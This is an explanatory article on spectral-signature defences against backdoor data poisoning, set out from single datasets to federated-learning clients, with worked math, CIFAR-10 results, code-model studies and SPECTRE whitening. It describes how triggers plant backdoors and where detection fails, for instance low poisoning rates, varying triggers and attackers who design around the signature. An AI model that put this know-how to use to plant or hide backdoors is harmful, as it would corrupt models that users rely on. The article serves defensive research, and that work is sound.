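# Detecting poisoned clients from averaged activations of the target class: spectral signatures and their use in federated learning

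## What is a poisoned client, and what can the server see of it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, such as phones or hospitals. Each owner, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which combines the results. Since the server never receives the data, a few dishonest clients can tamper with the shared model. They may plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model assign any input carrying a particular mark to a class the attacker chose, while the model works normally on all other inputs. A poisoned client is one whose local data contain examples doctored for this purpose.

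One way to find such clients is to have each client report the model's average activations on its examples of one class. The server then looks for clients whose averages stand out along the direction in which the averages vary most. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) developed the idea for single training examples, and *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) extended it to clients.

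### Classifiers and activations

A classifier is a function that takes an input, say a photograph of a road sign, and returns one of a fixed list of classes: stop, yield, speed limit and so on. The classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which compute the answer in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the layer before it produced, multiplies it by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function. In symbols, layer i computes

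a_i = φ(W_i a_(i−1) + b_i),

where W_i holds the weights, b_i the constants, and φ is the non-linear function. The starting point a_0 is the image itself, as a list of pixel values. A final step turns the output of the last of these layers into one probability per class, and the most probable class is the prediction. Training means adjusting the weights and constants until the predictions match the labels on a large set of examples.

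The layers between the image and the final step are called hidden layers. The vector a_i that a hidden layer produces for one input is that input's activation at that layer, which papers also call a representation. The handwritten-digit classifier in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) has 512 units in its last hidden layer, so each image's activation there is a list of 512 numbers, or a point in a space with 512 axes. The final step uses only those numbers, so they must contain whatever information the network uses to tell one class from another.

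### The backdoor

In an example from Wang and colleagues, an attacker pastes a small white square onto training photographs of stop signs and changes their labels from "stop" to "yield". The square is the trigger, yield signs are the target class, "yield" is the target label, and each altered photograph is a poisoned sample. Because every training photograph with the square is labeled "yield", the model learns to associate the square with that label. The trained model classifies ordinary stop signs correctly but classifies a stop sign with the white square as a yield sign.

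This kind of attack is hard to detect because the model behaves normally on ordinary inputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates backdoor poisoning from "availability" poisoning, in which the attacker tries to make the model worse at everything. Ordinary accuracy checks usually expose an availability attack, but they give the defender almost no information about a backdoor because the test images don't carry the trigger.

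Gu and colleagues showed how well this works with real road signs. They poisoned the training set of a US traffic sign detector so that it would label stop signs bearing a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, as speed-limit signs. The backdoored detector averaged 89.3 percent accuracy on clean images, against 90.0 percent for one trained on clean data, and misclassified 90.3 percent of the stop signs with the square. They then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, fell more than the average, from 88.3 to 82.9 percent, but a user would need a clean baseline to notice.

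Two numbers describe such an outcome, and nearly every experiment on backdoor defences reports both:

- Main task accuracy is the share of clean test inputs that the model classifies correctly.
- Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class.

A defender wants the first high and the second low. The second may not be zero even without an attack, because a model sometimes mistakes one class for another. When Tran and colleagues trained networks on clean data and tested them on triggered images, the networks put between 0 and 8 percent of the images in the attacker's class, depending on the pair of classes and the trigger. A defence can't reasonably be expected to bring the second below those figures.

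The attacker doesn't need many poisoned images either. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes. Tran and colleagues found that 250 poisoned images in one class could be enough to make the model misclassify about 90 percent of triggered test images, while its accuracy on clean images stayed at the usual 92 to 93 percent.

### One round of federated learning

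In all of these experiments one party held the whole training set and could, in principle, have looked through it. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed an arrangement in which nobody can. They had phones in mind: the photographs people take and the words they type are good training data, and also exactly what people don't want to upload. Training proceeds in rounds, and one round goes like this:

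1. The server picks a set of clients from those available.
2. Each chosen client downloads the current weights of the shared model.
3. The client trains that model for a while on its own data, which gives it slightly different weights.
4. The client sends back the new weights, or equivalently the change in them. This is its update.
5. The server combines the updates into a new shared model, and the next round begins.

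The last step of McMahan and colleagues' algorithm, Federated Averaging, is a weighted mean of the clients' models, in which clients with more data count for more. If client k has n_k training examples and arrives at weights w_k, and the participating clients have n examples in total, then the new shared model is the sum of (n_k/n) w_k over those clients.

Federated learning on phones typically draws 50 to 5,000 devices into each round and runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) by Avent, Kairouz and colleagues. A federation of hospitals or banks might have between 2 and 100 members, nearly all of them always available. A given phone will probably take part only once in the training of a model, and the server has no lasting identifier for it. The server therefore can't build up a record of each phone's past updates, and has to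 judge it on what it sends in the current round.

A poisoned client in the road-sign example is a participant whose folder of "yield" images includes stop signs with white squares. It can follow the protocol exactly, training on its folder and sending an update that pushes the shared model towards associating the square with "yield". Wang and colleagues assume that malicious clients may use any data but compute and report honestly, and that they make up a fraction α of each round's participants, with α below one half. NIST also describes a stronger attacker, who skips the doctored data and writes a malicious update directly. Any method based on averaged activations depends on honest computation, because the client itself does the averaging and could otherwise report whatever vector it thought looked innocent. Wang and colleagues suggest that trusted hardware on the client's device could enforce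 honesty.

### What reaches the server

A person looking through the poisoned client's "yield" folder would spot the poisoned samples in seconds. The server can't look, because federated learning is meant to keep the samples with the clients. What the server receives instead depends on the design of the system.

In the plain version of federated learning, the server receives each client's update separately. The updates are long lists of numbers and contain no pictures, but the server can compare them and look for unusual ones. It can also ask each client for a small extra summary, the averaged activation for a given label. The client computes this by running its samples with that label through the current model and averaging their activations. Averaging hides the individual samples if there are several, but a client with a single yield-sign photograph would be sending that photograph's exact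 activation.

Individual updates can also reveal a lot about a user. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts the next word on a phone keyboard. In common designs, each word in the vocabulary has at least one weight that changes only if the user typed that word, so anyone who reads the update can list the user's recent words. Federated Averaging needs only the sum of the updates, so the paper proposes secure aggregation, a protocol that gives the server the sum and nothing else.

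Secure aggregation hides each client's update behind random masks that cancel when the server adds the updates together. For example, if two clients hold the numbers 5 and 9 and all arithmetic is modulo 100, they can privately agree on a random number, such as 40. The first client adds it and sends 45, and the second subtracts it and sends 69, which is 9 − 40 modulo 100. The server can't learn either client's number from one message alone, because the random number could have been anything, but the two messages add up to 114, which is 14 modulo 100, the correct total. In the full protocol, every pair of clients shares a mask with one random number for each entry in the update, and further steps repair the sum if a client drops out partway through.

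Secure aggregation protects privacy but makes poisoned clients harder to find, because a sum over a thousand clients doesn't show which of them shifted it in an unusual direction. *SAFELearning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) points out that most methods for detecting anomalous clients need the individual models in readable form, so secure aggregation helps the attacker. Its compromise is to reveal sums over small random subgroups. *RAIN* (2026) describes the same conflict in systems that add noise to updates and shuffle them so that nobody can link an update to its sender. Wang and colleagues assume the plain setting, in which the server receives each client's update separately.

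### Mean, covariance and top direction

Given a collection of activations, the server (or anyone else) needs a way to say which ones stand out. A real activation has hundreds of coordinates, but two are enough to show the calculation. Take five samples labelled "yield", four clean and one poisoned:

| Sample | Activation | Difference from the mean (3, 3) | Position along the top direction |
|---|---|---|---|
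| clean | (1, 2) | (−2, −1) | −2.1 |
| clean | (3, 2) | (0, −1) | −0.7 |
| clean | (2, 1) | (−1, −2) | −2.1 |
| clean | (2, 3) | (−1, 0) | −0.7 |
| poisoned | (7, 7) | (4, 4) | 5.7 |

A client holding these five samples would send their coordinate-by-coordinate mean, (3, 3), as its averaged activation. Without the poisoned sample, it would send (2, 2).

The variance of a coordinate is the average of its squared differences from the mean. For the first coordinate this is (4 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 16)/5 = 4.4, and for the second it is also 4.4. The covariance of the two coordinates is the average of the products of their differences, (2 + 0 + 2 + 0 + 16)/5 = 4. It is positive because samples with a high first coordinate tend to have a high second one. The covariance matrix C is the square table of these values, with rows (4.4, 4) and (4, 4.4).

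The variance of the points along any direction is vᵀCv, where C is the covariance matrix and v is a vector of length one in that direction. It is 8.4 along the rising diagonal and 0.4 along the falling diagonal. No direction has a larger variance than the rising diagonal, so that is the top direction, also called the first eigenvector of the covariance matrix or the first principal component. The last column of the table shows each sample's position along this direction, measured from the mean. The clean samples are close together on one side, and the poisoned one is far out on the other.

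The poisoned sample is also the reason this is the top direction. The four clean points have a variance of 0.5 in every direction, so on their own they have no top direction. Adding one distant point creates one, which runs from the clean group to that point.

### Why the search stays within one class

Poisoned samples are more likely to stand out as the most unusual when the server compares only samples labeled "yield", because most of the variation between classes disappears. If the server pooled the activations of all road signs, the calculation would mostly find differences between classes. Training separates stop signs from yield signs in activation space so that the final step can tell them apart, and a few poisoned samples would have little effect compared with those large differences.

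Chen, Carvalho and colleagues explain in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) that the network classifies a clean yield sign from the features of yield signs, but classifies a poisoned image labelled "yield" from the features of a stop sign together with the trigger. The activations should therefore differ even though the label is the same. When they plotted last-hidden-layer activations for poisoned classes of digits, traffic signs and film reviews, each class split into two visible clusters. The class of film reviews they had left clean did not. Gu and colleagues had already found something similar in one of their traffic-sign networks, where three groups of units in a late layer became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

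Tran and colleagues compared 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned training examples with the same label. The two groups separated along the top direction of the activations but overlapped along the top direction of the raw pixels, where a tiny trigger has little effect compared with everything else that varies between photographs. Their explanation is that training amplifies anything that helps to predict the label, and the trigger predicts it very well.

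To search within a class, the defender must first choose one. Tran and colleagues have all the data, so they check every label in turn. In federated learning, each client has to average its activations over samples with a particular label, so the server must specify the label in its request. Wang and colleagues first assume that the defender knows the target class, then relax this to a list of suspected classes, with a separate average for each.

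## How do spectral signatures find poisoned samples within one class?

The example with five yield signs shows most of the method, which is to find the direction in which the activations vary most and treat the samples far out along it as suspect. Tran and colleagues turned this into an algorithm for a defender who has the whole training set, proved that it works under a certain condition, and tested it on CIFAR-10.

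### The algorithm

The defender needs the suspect training set, a network to train on it, and an upper limit on how many poisoned samples a class might contain. The steps are:

1. Train the network on the whole suspect set, poisoned samples included.
2. Pick a label. Run every training sample with that label through the trained network and record its activation R(x) at a chosen hidden layer.
3. Compute the mean of these activations and subtract it from each of them.
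4. Stack the centred activations as the rows of a matrix M and compute its top right singular vector v. This is the top direction of the class.
5. Give each sample the score τ = ((R(x) − mean) · v)², its squared position along v.
6. Remove the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones.
7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

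The score is a square because v and −v describe the same direction equally well, so the sign of a position does not show which side is poisoned. In the yield-sign example, the four clean samples score 4.5, 0.5, 4.5 and 0.5, and the poisoned one scores 32.

The defender first trains a network that contains the backdoor, because the poisoned samples stand out only if the network has learned to react to the trigger. The defender discards this network after using it to find those samples.

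The algorithm removes clean images along with poisoned ones. If an attacker adds 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000, it removes 750, at least 250 of them clean. Over all ten CIFAR-10 classes, it removes 7,500 images to get rid of 500. It also cannot conclude that a class is clean, since some samples always have the highest scores. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which applies the same score to medical images, addresses this by flagging the top 10 percent of each class and counting only those that a clustering method also flags. Its tests include datasets with no poison, to measure the remaining false alarms.

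### Where the idea comes from

The score comes from robust mean estimation, the statistical problem of estimating a distribution's mean from samples when an adversary has replaced a fraction ε of them with arbitrary points. The median works well when each sample is a single number, but when each sample has hundreds of coordinates, taking the median of each one can give an error that grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. Generalisations of the median that avoid this are too slow to compute. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) gave the first fast algorithms whose error doesn't grow with the number of coordinates. Jerry Li co-wrote both that paper and the one on backdoors.

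Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain why the outliers are hard to detect one at a time. If clean points have variance 1 in each of d directions, a typical clean point lies about √d from the mean, which is 22.6 for d = 512. An outlier at that distance therefore looks ordinary to a defender who measures only distance. But if 5 percent of the points lie at that distance in the same direction, together they move the mean by 0.05 × 22.6 = 1.13, and each is more than 22 standard deviations from the clean mean along that direction.

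Outliers scattered in random directions mostly cancel and barely move the mean, so missing them does little harm. Outliers that do shift the mean lie in a shared direction, which increases the variance along it. To move the mean by δ, a fraction ε of the points must lie on average δ/ε away in that direction, which adds at least ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance there. In the example, this is about 25.6, compared with a clean variance of 1. The top eigenvector of the covariance matrix gives the direction.

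Diakonikolas and Kane trace the use of the top eigenvector for removing outliers to earlier work on learning linear separators from maliciously corrupted data. The term "spectral signature" is newer. The University of Washington's *Lecture 4* (2025) uses it for the general fact that a few outliers can't shift the mean of a well-behaved distribution without producing unusually large eigenvalues. A large eigenvalue is a sign that something has shifted the mean, and its eigenvector indicates where to look for the outliers.

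Statisticians apply the squared score repeatedly, whereas Tran and colleagues apply it once. In the filter in the University of Washington's *Lecture 5* (2025), all points start with equal weight. The algorithm computes the scores, reduces each point's weight in proportion to its score, and recomputes the top direction. It repeats these steps until the largest variance falls below a fixed constant. Repetition matters because an adversary can spread outliers over many perpendicular directions, and a single pass measures only one. But the stopping rule needs a known limit on the clean variance, and nobody knows in advance how much the activations of clean bird photographs should vary. Tran and colleagues make a single cut of a fixed size, so they have to guess the amount of poison instead.

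### What poison does to the covariance

Call the distribution of clean activations in the class D, with mean μ_D and covariance matrix Σ_D, and the distribution of poisoned activations W, with mean μ_W and covariance matrix Σ_W. A fraction ε of the class is poisoned. The class as a whole is then a mixture F with mean

μ_F = (1−ε)μ_D + εμ_W.

The separation between the poisoned and clean means is Δ = μ_W − μ_D. The clean group's mean is at −εΔ relative to the overall mean, and the poisoned group's mean is at (1−ε)Δ.

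The spread of a group around a point other than its own mean is its own covariance plus a term for the offset. For the clean group, that gives Σ_D + ε²ΔΔᵀ, where ΔΔᵀ is the square table of products of the entries of Δ. For the poisoned group it gives Σ_W + (1−ε)²ΔΔᵀ. Weight the two by 1−ε and ε and add them. The coefficient of ΔΔᵀ is (1−ε)ε² + ε(1−ε)², which simplifies to ε(1−ε), so

Σ_F = (1−ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ.

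The first two terms come from the spread within each group. The last term adds ε(1−ε)(v·Δ)² to the variance along a unit vector v. This addition is largest when v points along Δ and zero when v is perpendicular to Δ.

We can check the formula on the yield-sign example, where ε was 0.2, the clean mean was (2, 2) and the poisoned sample was at (7, 7). Then Δ = (5, 5), and every entry of ΔΔᵀ is 25, so the last term adds 0.16 × 25 = 4 to every entry. The clean group adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to each diagonal entry, and the single poisoned sample has no spread of its own to add. The covariance matrix therefore has rows (4.4, 4) and (4, 4.4), as before.

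### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues call the two groups spectrally separable if some threshold t along the top direction has fewer than a fraction ε of the clean samples beyond it and fewer than a fraction ε of the poisoned samples within it. Their lemma gives a sufficient condition. Suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. Then the groups are separable if

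|Δ|² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

If σ² = 1 and ε = 0.05, the squared length of Δ must be at least 6/0.05 = 120, so the two means must be at least about 11 standard deviations apart. At that distance, the poison adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 120 = 5.7 to the variance along Δ, which would otherwise be at most 1.

Smaller doses of poison need more distance:

| ε | Squared length of Δ in the lemma | Length of Δ | Variance the poison adds | Squared length that a corrected proof needs |
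|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 7.7 | 5.4 | 74 |
| 0.05 | 120 | 11.0 | 5.7 | 120 |
| 0.01 | 600 | 24.5 | 5.9 | 518 |
| 0.001 | 6,000 | 77.5 | 6.0 | 5,017 |

The added variance hardly changes from row to row. In effect, the lemma requires the poison to contribute nearly six times the clean variance, and fewer poisoned samples can do that only if each lies further from the clean ones. An attacker who uses fewer poisoned samples is therefore harder to catch with this method, provided the backdoor still works. *SPECTRE* (2021), which calls the method the PCA defense, reports correct detection when there are at least 512 poisoned samples.

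The last column is there because the published proof has two slips. Its argument has two parts. The top direction v must point roughly along Δ, since the variance along Δ is already at least ε(1−ε)|Δ|² and no direction can reach that much without a good share of Δ in it. In symbols,

(v·Δ)² ≥ |Δ|² − σ²/(ε(1−ε)).

For ε = 0.05 and |Δ|² = 120, this gives (v·Δ)² ≥ 98.9, so the two group centres are at least 9.95 apart along v. At this minimum separation, the clean centre is 0.50 from the overall mean, and the poisoned centre is 9.45 from it on the other side.

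By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction ε of any distribution lies more than σ/√ε (here 4.47) from its mean. At least 95 percent of the clean samples therefore lie within 0.50 + 4.47 = 4.97 of the overall mean, and at least 95 percent of the poisoned samples lie more than 9.45 − 4.47 = 4.98 from it, so a threshold between 4.97 and 4.98 separates most of the clean samples from most of the poisoned ones.

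One slip is in the stated bound on (v·Δ)², which is 2σ²/ε. With that bound, the next step would allow up to 5.8ε of the poisoned samples to fall within the threshold, instead of ε. The paper's own chain of inequalities gives 4σ²/ε, which is what the next step requires. The other slip is a missing factor of 1−2ε, which comes from measuring positions from the overall mean rather than the clean one. With both corrected, a constant of 6 is enough for ε up to about 0.05, but at ε = 0.1 it must be about 7.4. These slips don't undermine the idea, and Tran and colleagues describe their constants as somewhat arbitrary, but the 6 is best read as a rough single-digit value.

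Separability also guarantees slightly less than full removal of the poisoned samples. Up to a fraction ε of the clean samples may lie beyond the threshold, and in the worst case they have the highest scores of all. Removing the highest-scoring 1.5ε of samples could then remove mostly clean samples and only about half of the poisoned ones. Removing the top 2ε would remove every sample beyond the threshold.

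A version of the lemma for finite samples replaces 6 with 10 and requires on the order of (d log n)/ε samples, where d is the number of units in the layer and n is the number of samples. For 512 units and ε = 0.05, d/ε alone is 10,240, about twice the size of a CIFAR-10 class. The theory explains why the method might work on a real dataset but doesn't guarantee it.

### Why activations work and pixels don't

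The lemma also shows why the defender can't skip the network and look for outliers among the raw images. |Δ|² has to be large relative to σ², and with raw pixels it is far too small. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. A one-pixel trigger changes three of them, so if the values run from 0 to 1, the trigger contributes at most 3 to |Δ|². But photographs also differ in brightness. If overall brightness varies with a standard deviation of only 0.1, the variance along the direction in which all values increase equally is 3,072 × 0.01, or about 31. At ε = 0.05, the lemma would then require |Δ|² to be almost 3,700.

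The poisoned images also show a different subject from the clean ones, such as aeroplanes rather than birds. This adds to Δ, but evidently not enough, because Tran and colleagues still couldn't detect the poison in the pixels after they switched off the random flips and shifts that move the trigger around during training. Training improves the ratio because it amplifies the trigger and need not preserve most differences in brightness.

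Finding poisoned samples from their activations requires the right direction. Tran and colleagues compared the lengths of the activation vectors and their positions along a random direction, and the clean and poisoned groups overlapped heavily on both measures. This is unsurprising given the 512-dimensional example, where poisoned points at distance 22.6 have ordinary lengths. A random direction captures on average only 1/512 of the squared length of Δ, which leaves a gap of about one standard deviation between the groups.

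### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Tran and colleagues trained a ResNet image classifier on CIFAR-10 after adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class of 5,000. They label these doses 5 and 10 percent, though the poisoned images make up 4.8 and 9.1 percent of the enlarged class. The triggers were a single pixel, an X or an L, with random colours and positions for most runs. They took activations from the second-to-last residual unit, a block of layers near the output, because using it removed the most poisoned images on average, though many other late layers also worked.

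Poisoned samples clearly raised the largest singular value of the centred activations. Singular values measure the total spread along each leading direction. The largest rose from 1,194 for birds alone to 1,613 when poisoned aeroplanes were among them. For cats, poisoned cars raised it from 1,017 to 1,884.

These figures allow a rough test of the lemma. The poisoned aeroplanes moved the mean activation of the bird class by 6.19. If there were 500 of them, the shift is 0.091 times the length of Δ, so |Δ| is about 68 and its square about 4,600. Squaring the singular value for clean birds and dividing by 5,000 gives a top variance of about 285. The lemma would then require a squared separation of about 18,800, four times the actual value. For the cats, the required value is about twice the actual one.

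Yet in every listed run with 500 poisoned images labelled "bird", the algorithm removed at least 493 of them. The lemma's condition is sufficient but far from necessary, largely because it relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which allows for the worst possible distribution. To be sure of covering 95 percent of a distribution, the inequality requires a band of 4.47 standard deviations on each side of the mean, while 1.96 is enough for a normal distribution.

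Some of the runs came out as follows:

| Target class | Poisoned images | Attack success before removal | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining | Same test on a clean-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
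| horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

In the full results, the algorithm removed every poisoned image in 20 of 36 ResNet runs. The worst run, shown in the first row, left 57. After retraining, attack success was never more than 1.5 percentage points above that of a model trained on clean data, and accuracy on clean images stayed between 92 and 93 percent or slightly higher. So removing some clean images as well did no visible damage, at least on a dataset with thousands of images per class. Results for VGG, another type of image classifier, were similar, and the worst run left 23 of 500 poisoned images.

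The method tended to miss more poisoned images when the backdoor was weaker. All six ResNet runs that left seven or more poisoned images had an attack success rate below 90 percent before removal, and no run above 90 percent left more than four. This fits the idea that the signature comes from the network's own reaction to the trigger, because a network that has only partly learned the backdoor would not move the representations of poisoned images as far from those of clean ones. The missed images were harmless in these experiments because there were too few to plant the backdoor again. They would matter more to a defender who can't retrain from scratch.

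### A class with two kinds of clean image

Clean classes can also have groups within them. In the published NeurIPS (2018) reviews of the paper, two of the four reviewers asked what would happen to a class like "mammals", which might contain bears, dogs and cats. Tran and colleagues tested a case like this in the published paper by merging cats and dogs into one class called "pets" and poisoning it with cars. The algorithm removed every poisoned car in all eight listed runs. When they reversed the attack and labelled poisoned pets as cars, between zero and six poisoned images remained, and attack success after retraining was at most 0.25 percent.

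By the mixture formula, two clean groups of equal size add a quarter of their squared separation to the variance, since ε(1−ε) is 0.25 when ε is one half. Poison that makes up 5 percent of the class adds only 0.0475 times its squared separation from the clean samples. If the two separations are at right angles and nothing else varies much, the poisoned cars have to lie more than about 2.3 times as far from the pets as the cats lie from the dogs for the top direction to separate the cars from the pets. The poisoned cars apparently were that far away in the network's representation.

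One reviewer reasonably remained unconvinced after the authors' reply. The test doesn't include an attacker who knows about the defence, or harmless outliers, such as a small group of penguins among the birds, which the algorithm couldn't distinguish from poison. Tran and colleagues presented the signature as a property of "all known backdoor attacks", and later attackers set out to design attacks without it. Even without such an attacker, v can follow unrelated variation among the clean samples, a failure that *SPECTRE* tries to fix with whitening.

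### Choosing the settings

A defender applying the algorithm to a new kind of data must choose a layer, how many samples to remove, and whether to use more than one direction. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested how much these choices matter for models that summarise Python functions in a sentence. The attacker plants a trigger in the code, such as a line that never runs, and trains the model to respond with a fixed false summary. Researchers in this area usually score samples along the top ten directions instead of one, and remove a fraction of the samples equal to 1.5 times the poisoning rate. Le and colleagues compared this setting with 27 others against three kinds of trigger at three poisoning rates.

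They count the usual setting as worse than the best one in six of the nine cases, although in one of the six both reduced attack success to zero. Against triggers that vary from sample to sample according to a grammar, for example, at a 5 percent poisoning rate, the usual setting left attack success at 100 percent, while the best one reduced it to 4.3 percent.

The best number of directions depended on the amount of poison. At a 1 percent poisoning rate, attack success averaged 98 percent with one to three directions and 11 percent with ten or more. At 5 and 10 percent, fewer directions did slightly better, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The term ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ may explain this. For the same separation, 1 percent poison adds about a ninth as much variance as 10 percent poison, so the direction it creates may rank behind several directions of ordinary variation, and a defender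 who checks only the first will miss it. In a smaller test at 1 percent poison on Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent code model, going from 10 to 50 directions halved attack success for two kinds of trigger, but the third still succeeded every time.

Le and colleagues also found that the share of poisoned samples removed poorly predicts whether the defence worked. Across all their settings, its rank correlation with the drop in attack success after retraining was only 0.31. A model can learn a backdoor from the few poisoned samples that remain, so the defender has to retrain the model and test it, as Tran and colleagues did. Choosing how many directions to use is even harder, because the best number depends on the poisoning rate, which a defender doesn't know in practice.

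## What if the poison does not lie along the dominant direction?

The method of Tran and colleagues works when the poison creates the top direction, as the one distant sample did in the yield-sign example. But clean photographs of deer also differ in pose, background and lighting, and some of those differences remain in the activations. If they make the clean activations vary more along some direction than the whole class varies along Δ, the top direction reflects those differences, and a sample's position along it may have nothing to do with poison.

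The figures for poisoned birds suggest that the poison may produce the top direction by only a small margin. By the mixture formula, 500 poisoned images add about 380 to the variance along Δ, while the top variance among clean birds is about 285. With 250 poisoned images, the addition would be only about 210, and whether the poison still produced the top direction would depend on how much clean birds already varied along Δ.

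### A worked example

Suppose that activations have two coordinates and that the clean samples have covariance matrix diag(25, 0.25). Five percent of the class is poisoned, with the same covariance as the clean samples but a mean shifted by Δ = (0, 4). The clean standard deviation along the second axis is 0.5, so the poisoned mean is 8 standard deviations from the clean mean, and the poisoned samples would be easy to spot along that axis.

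The top direction is the first axis, where the variance stays at 25. The poison adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 16 = 0.76 to the variance along the second axis, raising it from 0.25 to about 1. The poisoned and clean samples have the same mean and spread along the first axis, so removing the 7.5 percent of samples with the highest scores would remove about 7.5 percent of the poisoned ones, the same as removing samples at random.

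Whitening corrects this by rescaling the data so that the clean part has variance 1 in every direction. Here that means dividing the first coordinate by 5 and the second by 0.5:

| | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| Clean variance | 25 | 0.25 |
| Variance with poison | 25 | 1.01 |
| Separation | 0 | 4 |
| Clean variance after whitening | 1 | 1 |
| Variance with poison after whitening | 1 | 4.04 |
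| Separation after whitening | 0 | 8 |

The second axis is now the top direction, so the poison can be detected. The poisoned samples are still 8 standard deviations from the clean ones, as they were before whitening. Whitening only removed the larger initial variance that had made the first axis the top direction.

When there are more coordinates and they are correlated, whitening replaces each activation h with Σ_D^(−1/2)(h − μ_D), where μ_D and Σ_D are the mean and covariance of the clean activations.

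### Why not just use more directions?

A simpler remedy, and the usual one for code models, is to score each sample by the length of its centred activation's projection onto the top ten directions together. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020) proposed this in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* for models that predict a function's name from its code, because they suspected that triggers made of code affect many dimensions of the activations.

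In several tests, the method found few of the poisoned samples with one direction and many with more, although adding directions did not always help. Results with ten directions varied widely. For one type of model trained on Python, with its encoder's output as the activation, the method removed at least 99.8 percent of the poisoned samples in all eight settings. For the same type of model trained on Java, it removed only 3.9 percent when the trigger varied from sample to sample and the poisoning rate was 1 percent.

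In the worked example, using both directions without whitening means scoring each sample by its squared distance from the mean. This score averages about 25 for clean samples, with a standard deviation of about 35 if they are normally distributed, and nearly all of it comes from the first coordinate. Poisoning adds only about 14, which is small compared with that spread. After whitening, the score averages about 2 for clean samples and 60 for poisoned ones.

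### Whitening with the wrong covariance

The defender doesn't know the clean covariance, because that would require knowing which samples are clean. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, noted that scores based on leading directions perform poorly when the clean data vary a lot in some directions, and they used separate clean data for whitening. In one test, they looked for words from Wikipedia articles mixed into a passage from a Sherlock Holmes novel, and estimated the covariance from another passage of Sherlock Holmes. A defender with a suspect training set may not have separate clean data.

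Whitening with the covariance of the whole class, poison included, would not expose the poison. In the worked example, it would rescale both variances to exactly 1, leaving no top direction. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022), a later version of the paper by Wang and colleagues, notes that in high dimensions the top direction after such whitening is effectively random.

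Poisoned samples might still be longer than clean ones after this kind of whitening, but not by much, because the poison has inflated the variance that the whitening divides by. However far the poisoned group lies from the clean samples, its displacement adds at most (1−ε)/ε to its members' average squared length, which is 19 for ε = 0.05. With 50 coordinates, the squared lengths of normally distributed clean samples average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, so even an extra 19 would leave many poisoned samples among the clean ones.

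### SPECTRE step by step

Hayase, Kong, Somani and Oh designed *SPECTRE* to estimate the clean covariance from the poisoned data themselves. The name stands for Spectral Poison Excision Through Robust Estimation. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, as before, and collects the activations of one class. The procedure then goes as follows:

1. Centre the activations, find their top k singular directions, and keep only each activation's k coordinates along them.
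2. Estimate the mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ of the clean samples with a method that tolerates a fraction ε of poison.
3. Whiten every sample, clean or poisoned, by computing h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(h − μ̂).
4. Give each whitened sample a QUE score.
5. Remove the highest-scoring samples, again 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned ones, and retrain.

Wang and colleagues later applied this procedure to clients' averaged activations under the name R-SPECTRE.

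### Estimating the clean covariance

The estimator in step 2 comes from *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2017) and extends the filter for robust mean estimation to covariances. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that estimating a covariance is mean estimation for a more complicated variable. If the data have mean zero, their covariance is the mean of the products xxᵀ, so poison that distorts the covariance must shift this mean. That shift increases the variance of the products, which depends on fourth powers of the data.

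The method assumes that clean data follow a normal distribution, which lets it judge when the variance is too high. If a normal variable has mean zero and variance s, its square has variance 2s². A much larger variance of the square is a sign of outliers.

In the worked example, the algorithm first pairs up the samples, subtracts one member of each pair from the other and divides by √2. The differences have mean zero and the same covariance as the original data, so the variance of their second coordinate is still 1.01. If they were normal, the squares of their second coordinates would have variance 2 × 1.01², or about 2.0. But about 9.5 percent of the pairs contain one clean and one poisoned sample, and the second coordinates of their differences lie near 2.8 or −2.8 instead of near 0. This raises the variance of the squares to about 6.4.

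The filter finds the combination of products with the largest excess of this kind, discards the pairs with extreme values, and repeats until no large excess remains. Here it would discard most of the mixed pairs, leaving the second variance close to its clean value of 0.25. The algorithm whitens the samples with the resulting covariance, then estimates the clean mean with the ordinary filter.

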